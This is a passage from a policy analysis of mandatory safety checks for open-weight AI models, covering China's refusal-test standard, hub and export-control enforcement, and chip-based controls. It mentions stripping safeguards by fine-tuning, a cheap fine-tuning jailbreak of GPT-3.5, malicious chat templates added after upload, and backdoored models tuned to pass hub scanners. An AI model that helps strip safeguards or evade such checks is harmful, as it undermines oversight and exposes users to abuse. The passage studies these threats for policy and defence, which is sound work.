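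The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, describes the tests. The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard, which isn't legally binding by itself, but companies use it to prepare for registration. The provider needs at least 2,000 questions that cover 31 types of risk, including threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It also needs two sets of questions for testing refusals:

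| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The third test limits how often a model may refuse harmless questions, because a model could pass the second test by refusing everything. This is a good idea that a hub could copy. The pass marks still allow many failures, since a service could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and pass the first test.

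Like any refusal test, the standard is limited as a check on open weights because a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Much of the standard also concerns political content, which a narrow minimum check would leave out.

Publishing weights probably doesn't trigger the registration or the tests. The Interim Measures apply to people who use generative AI to provide a service to the public in mainland China, directly or through an API. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Someone who only publishes weights provides no generated content. But the Measures don't expressly exempt open-weight models, so regulators could try to interpret them more broadly.

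In China, the duty to register a public chatbot falls on whoever runs it, not on whoever published the weights. If a Shanghai start-up downloads Qwen and builds a public chatbot with it, the start-up must register the chatbot. Alibaba must do the same for its own chatbot, so the leading Chinese open-weight models have often been through the registration tests in some form. But a service can include filters that don't come with the download, so a chatbot's registration is weak evidence about the safety of the weights behind it, and even weaker evidence about a modified copy on ModelScope.

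China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers a wider range of dangers than the standard. Version 2.0, published in 2025, warned that flaws in an open base model can spread to products built on it. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. These frameworks are guidance, so they don't require developers to get permission before publishing weights. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety tests, apparently by choice.

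### Has anyone built a two-tier regime?

The table compares the rules in force or in operation. It leaves out the bills in Congress and the separate bans on tools for making illegal images.

| Jurisdiction | Duty before release | Who can stop a release | Are open weights covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | None; developers can volunteer for a 30-day review | Nobody under the review programme | Excluded at first, according to most reports; possibly added since |
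| California | Publish a report, at the latest when the model comes out | Nobody under SB 53 | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations |
| EU, ordinary general-purpose models | Copyright policy and training-data summary, plus documentation unless the model is open-source | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve it first | Yes, with fewer duties |
| EU, models with systemic risk | All of the above, plus notification, testing and risk reduction | The Commission, in the same way | Yes, with no exemption |
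| China | Security assessment and registration of public services | The Cyberspace Administration, for services | Probably not, if the developer only publishes the weights |

None of these jurisdictions has a two-tier regime for distributing models. The EU has two levels of duties for general-purpose models, but both are compulsory, and a model's size and capability determine which applies. The jurisdictions' general AI rules apply to developers of large models or to operators of services, and don't require hubs to check uploads. A fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor could appear on Hugging Face without reaching any of the thresholds.

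The existing rules are also almost the opposite of the two-tier proposal. The US government's test for a serious danger is optional, while China requires a review of content. For now, a hub that wanted a minimum check for every upload would have to require it in its own terms of service.

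## Can the check be enforced, and at what cost?

A hub can enforce a minimum check on its own site, but nobody can enforce it everywhere a model might be shared. The check can keep people from downloading a harmful model by accident and make such models harder to find for people who want them, but it can't stop a determined group from using weights it already has or can get elsewhere.

### Where a refusal could bind

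| Who or what could refuse | What it can check | How a model gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results and purpose | Someone else modifies an earlier release |
| Hub | The file, its page and the uploader's account | Another hub, a private link or peer-to-peer sharing |
| Cloud host | The file, the customer and possibly each request | Another provider, or the user's own computer |
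| Program that runs models | The exact file, every time it loads | A different program, or an altered copy of the same one |
| Device | The program and, in principle, the file | A device without the check |
| Chip supplier | Who buys the chips and, with new hardware, how much computing they do | Old chips, resale or smuggling |

The developer is best placed to enforce the check, because no other copies of the model exist before release. But it judges its own product, and it cannot control models it has already published. Anyone who removes the refusals from a published model becomes the developer of a new one, which others may not know about until it appears online.

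When a hub refuses a model, the uploader loses free storage, a place in search results and easy downloads, but can still share the model over a peer-to-peer network such as BitTorrent. The uploader posts a short link containing a hash, and anyone who opens it downloads pieces of the file from other users while passing on the pieces they already have. No company stores the file, so there is no company to ask to remove it. Large models take longer to download but can still be shared this way. At 100 megabits a second, a 4.5-gigabyte model takes six minutes to download, and the 1.5-terabyte near-frontier model from the earlier example takes about 33 hours, or about eight and a half hours if compressed to 380 gigabytes.

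Uploaders could also avoid the check by using a foreign hub. If Hugging Face rejected a model to comply with an American law, the uploader could try ModelScope. The two hubs could share hashes of rejected files, but this would catch only exact copies.

A cloud host can do more because the model runs on its machines. It can close a customer's account, filter requests or switch the model off. Hugging Face has some of this power over Spaces, the demos it hosts. In June 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces and found that seven could be used to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Hugging Face could require a filter on these demos, but it can't add one to a model someone has downloaded.

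*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on home computers, where a cloud company can't monitor them. These programs could look up a file's hash before loading it and warn the user if a hub had withdrawn the file's pass. The warning would help people who downloaded a bad file months ago, whom the hub can no longer reach, but anyone who disliked it could switch programs.

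A device maker could enforce the same lookup more firmly, as Apple does for Mac programs. However, the operating system would have to recognise weights in every format, including any invented to avoid the check. Phones would be easier to control than laptops, whose owners expect to run their own code.

### What removal achieves once copies exist

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hugging Face had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosted many others that people could use for them. In July the hub had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", all of which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. Removing one of these models does little to hinder an attacker who can easily find a similar one on the same site.

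Removal is more effective when a model has no close substitute, as with an adapter trained on one private woman. Suppose such an adapter gets 20 downloads a day and the hub removes it after 30 days. By then, people have downloaded 600 copies that the hub can't recall. If the adapter had stayed up for the rest of the year, people would have downloaded it another 6,700 times. If half of those people find a copy elsewhere, the removal still prevents 3,350 downloads. A check at upload could also have prevented many of the first 600.

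Nobody seems to have measured what share of users find another copy of a deleted model. The best available figures are for re-uploads. Roughly one in ten of the models that Civitai deleted after banning depictions of real people reappeared on Hugging Face, not counting copies uploaded elsewhere. A single searchable re-upload may be enough for everyone who wants that model, so the share of users who still find a deleted model could be higher than the share of models that reappear.

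Removing files also does little if the uploader can post more. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that the hub took down some deepfake tools after earlier investigations, but that most of the users named in Transformer's own investigation still seemed to have accounts. They included one who had hosted a model for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Another user was hosting more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. Closing accounts for serious violations would at least make these uploaders start again, and identity checks would make that harder.

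A hub also has to detect changes to approved models. The Mir2k account added its malicious chat templates on 26 November, 12 days after uploading the first of its two models. A pass should therefore lapse whenever any file in the repository changes, and the new version should stay offline until it has been checked.

### Where export controls can reach

Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The US government used one in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department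 claimed that giving access to a model counts as exporting it, a position that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as new and legally uncertain. But the order worked at once because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled, and it could not have disabled them this way if it had published their weights.

An earlier American rule, issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but did not control open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The government withdrew the rule that May.

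It could instead require American developers to get a licence before publishing weights, while access can still be controlled. In practice this would restrict publication everywhere, since a developer can't offer a file to the public and reliably keep it from one country. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that developers would have to check who their customers are, which would destroy open access. It adds that export controls do little about misuse inside the United States. The second objection matters for a safety check, because a criminal in the United States can do as much harm with a model as a criminal abroad.

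American export controls are an even poorer fit for Chinese weights, which people can download from outside the United States. In July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for about 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The government could pressure American hubs and cloud companies instead. Lawfare reports that the debate has included liability for companies that host Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table". More than 230 technology companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Either liability or sanctions could make Chinese models much harder to get from American companies. But both would target models by their country of origin, so they would exclude a harmless Qwen derivative and miss a dangerous American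 model.

China has more direct power over its own developers. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its list of controlled technologies. It would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that in the meantime exporters must register any export of these technologies in advance, including when they license one abroad. Publishing weights under an open licence might count, but ChinaTalk finds it unclear what makes an AI model an export. The rule hasn't stopped all releases, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply later. It could do so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as gaining leverage over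 other countries.

Chip controls work earlier still, by limiting who can train the next large model. On 16 November the US Bureau of Industry and Security posted a rule against a common workaround, in which Chinese companies rent advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the bureau also claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. The rule could slow some developers of open models, but it doesn't affect whether they test a model before publishing it, or whether someone can run an already public model on a laptop.

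Khawam's argument therefore holds, although for most of the strongest open models, a check before release would have to be enforced in China. An American check would depend on Chinese cooperation or on which models American hubs and cloud providers agree to host.

### Would restriction make things worse?

Gomes argues that restricting open weights may displace the danger instead of reducing it, because people who lose access through monitored channels move to informal copies, foreign providers or smuggled hardware, where nobody can watch them. Poorer countries lose most, because they can't train their own large models. Another Just Security article predicts that ending American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese models.

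There is some evidence for displacement, but it is indirect. Gomes cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees used banned AI tools. Neither measures what people do when a hub refuses a particular model. Gomes is also discussing restrictions that offer no supervised alternative. A ban on all Chinese models would give many people a reason to leave the hub, but most would have no reason to leave over a minimum check that passes nearly every upload.

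The paper's second argument is that closed models have the same weakness. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 mentioned earlier went through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and cost less than $0.20. This is a good reason to check fine-tuning services too. But a company that runs such a service can inspect the training examples and close the account, which nobody can do when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model at home.

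Gomes would put more of the control in chips. One proposal, FlexHEG, adds a secure processor to an AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. The processor could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about it. The chip could also need a licence that expires unless the owner renews it, which would work even without a constant internet connection. Gomes proposes three starting rules:

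- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a compute threshold.
- The most capable models would run only as approved copies on verified hardware.
- Chips would regularly confirm that they were following the rules, and lose some functions if they didn't.

Like the EU's one-third rule, the first rule would miss the removal of a model's safeguards, the danger Gomes emphasises most, because removing them takes so little computing. The second rule conflicts with how people now use open weights. A developer would have to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could run them, and anyone who obtained an unencrypted copy could ignore the rule.

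Secure hardware is also far from ready for large models. Most systems protect only the computer's main processor, and in one comparison Gomes cites, graphics chips were about 12 times faster on average than these processors. Gomes acknowledges that older chips would stay in use for years and that the plan needs the cooperation of a few companies, mainly Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. Even a perfect system would mostly measure the amount of computing, so it couldn't show whether a woman depicted by an image adapter had agreed to it.

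The paper's case for liability is stronger where there is a company to sue. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, a business that deploys a modified model can be responsible for the damage it causes, which gives the business a reason to check the model first. Gomes accepts that liability doesn't address non-commercial misuse. An anonymous hobbyist may be impossible to identify or have no money to pay. Making hubs liable instead could lead them to block anything doubtful, so they would need protection from liability if they ran the required check and acted promptly on reports.

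### Delay, mistakes and appeals

An automated scan that takes seconds is almost no burden for a hobbyist. A wrongful block is a much greater burden, since the developer must work out what went wrong, then change the file or persuade somebody to look again, and volunteers may give up. If a check wrongly blocked 1% of the 2,400 or so models that Hugging Face receives each day, and each block led to an appeal that took two hours of staff time, the hub would need six people working eight-hour days on appeals. At the 5.6% false-alarm rate of the four combined scanners that Ali and Case tested, it would need about 34.

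Errors in the check can also reduce safety. Gomes warns that overly detailed rules produce false positives and costs that push users towards ungoverned alternatives. If a developer moves to a hub without checks after two wrongful blocks, their users move too.

Models that need a worst-case study cost much more to check, and few small developers could afford one. A public fund or the hub could pay for it when a small developer's model meets the trigger. Without such help, the rule would favour large companies even if every test were fair.

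Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), requiring the censor to decide quickly, go to court to uphold a ban and carry the burden of proof. These rules bind governments, so a private hub that wrote its own check would not have to follow them unless a law or contract required it.

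Deadlines are harder to set for weights than for films, because published weights cannot be recalled. If a reviewer misses the deadline on a minor flag, such as an unfamiliar chat template, the hub could publish the model with a warning. If the deadline passes while a near-frontier model is still awaiting a worst-case report, the case should go to an outside panel. Publishing the weights by default would reward a developer for submitting more material than the reviewers could read in time.

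### Nvidia, closed laboratories and the power to refuse

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would put one company at several of the points where the check could be enforced. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, publishes its own models and runs the NGC catalogue. When it announced the deal in September 2026, more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used Hugging Face, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

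Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face was still pending in mid-November, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story, reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia would gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Such inquiries don't always lead to a lawsuit. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with a range of chip, cloud and AI companies. But Jensen Huang, the chief executive who championed open models, has since resigned. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports that Colette Kress is running Nvidia for now and that Hugging Face's chief executive has promised to keep supporting open models. Such promises are less reliable when the people in charge can change before the deal closes.

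A mandatory check would give Nvidia a credible excuse to delay a competitor's model. Outsiders could detect such delays more easily if the hub published how many models it refused and how long each decision took, with separate figures for Nvidia and its main rivals. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is evidence that hubs are targets, so unreleased weights and test reports should stay on separate, better-protected systems.

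Critics also suspect the closed laboratories of commercial self-interest. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, which are cheaper than their own. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of the warnings suspicious. Both accept that the companies' safety concerns may be genuine.

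The companies mainly answer that open models are dangerous, and GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox partly support this. Anthropic can also point out that its draft bill would apply to Anthropic too. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, offers another defence, arguing that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers choosing free models over expensive ones is competition. Ball's argument is more about revenue than safety, so it tends to confirm the critics' suspicion.

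Opponents of restrictions have commercial interests too. Nvidia, which signed the letter against restricting open models, sells chips to people who run them. Policymakers should judge a proposed rule by what it requires. A requirement to test open and closed models for the same dangerous skills is hard to dismiss as protectionism. It would still burden open-weight developers more, because they can't rely on tightening controls after release. The extra burden is justified because published weights can't be recalled, but that doesn't justify blocking small models that pose no comparable danger.

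### Whom a check at the hub would stop

Careless users would benefit most from the check, because they aren't looking for a harmful model and usually take whatever the hub offers. The five malicious GGUF models Düzgün found were all advertised as uncensored. A format check at upload would have rejected Mir2k's two files before anyone could run them.

The effect on opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy, is less certain. Engadget reports that 6.7% of the sexual requests the researchers' decoy image editors received in a week targeted a minor, which is about 53 requests. The people who sent them had found a free tool that needed no technical skill. Some would give up if they had to find a model in a private chat group and install it themselves, but others would follow somebody's instructions. A hub could reduce this misuse considerably by refusing models built for it, closing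 the uploaders' accounts and filtering its own demos.

The check would barely affect well-resourced adversaries. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although the parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely military ties. This was legal, and a government or large criminal group could use similar intermediaries to get weights. It could also fine-tune models itself on private machines.

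Such an adversary does need a hub if it wants other people to run a backdoored model. It would have to upload the model under a plausible name, attract downloads and pass the check, perhaps by testing the model against the hub's scanner beforehand.
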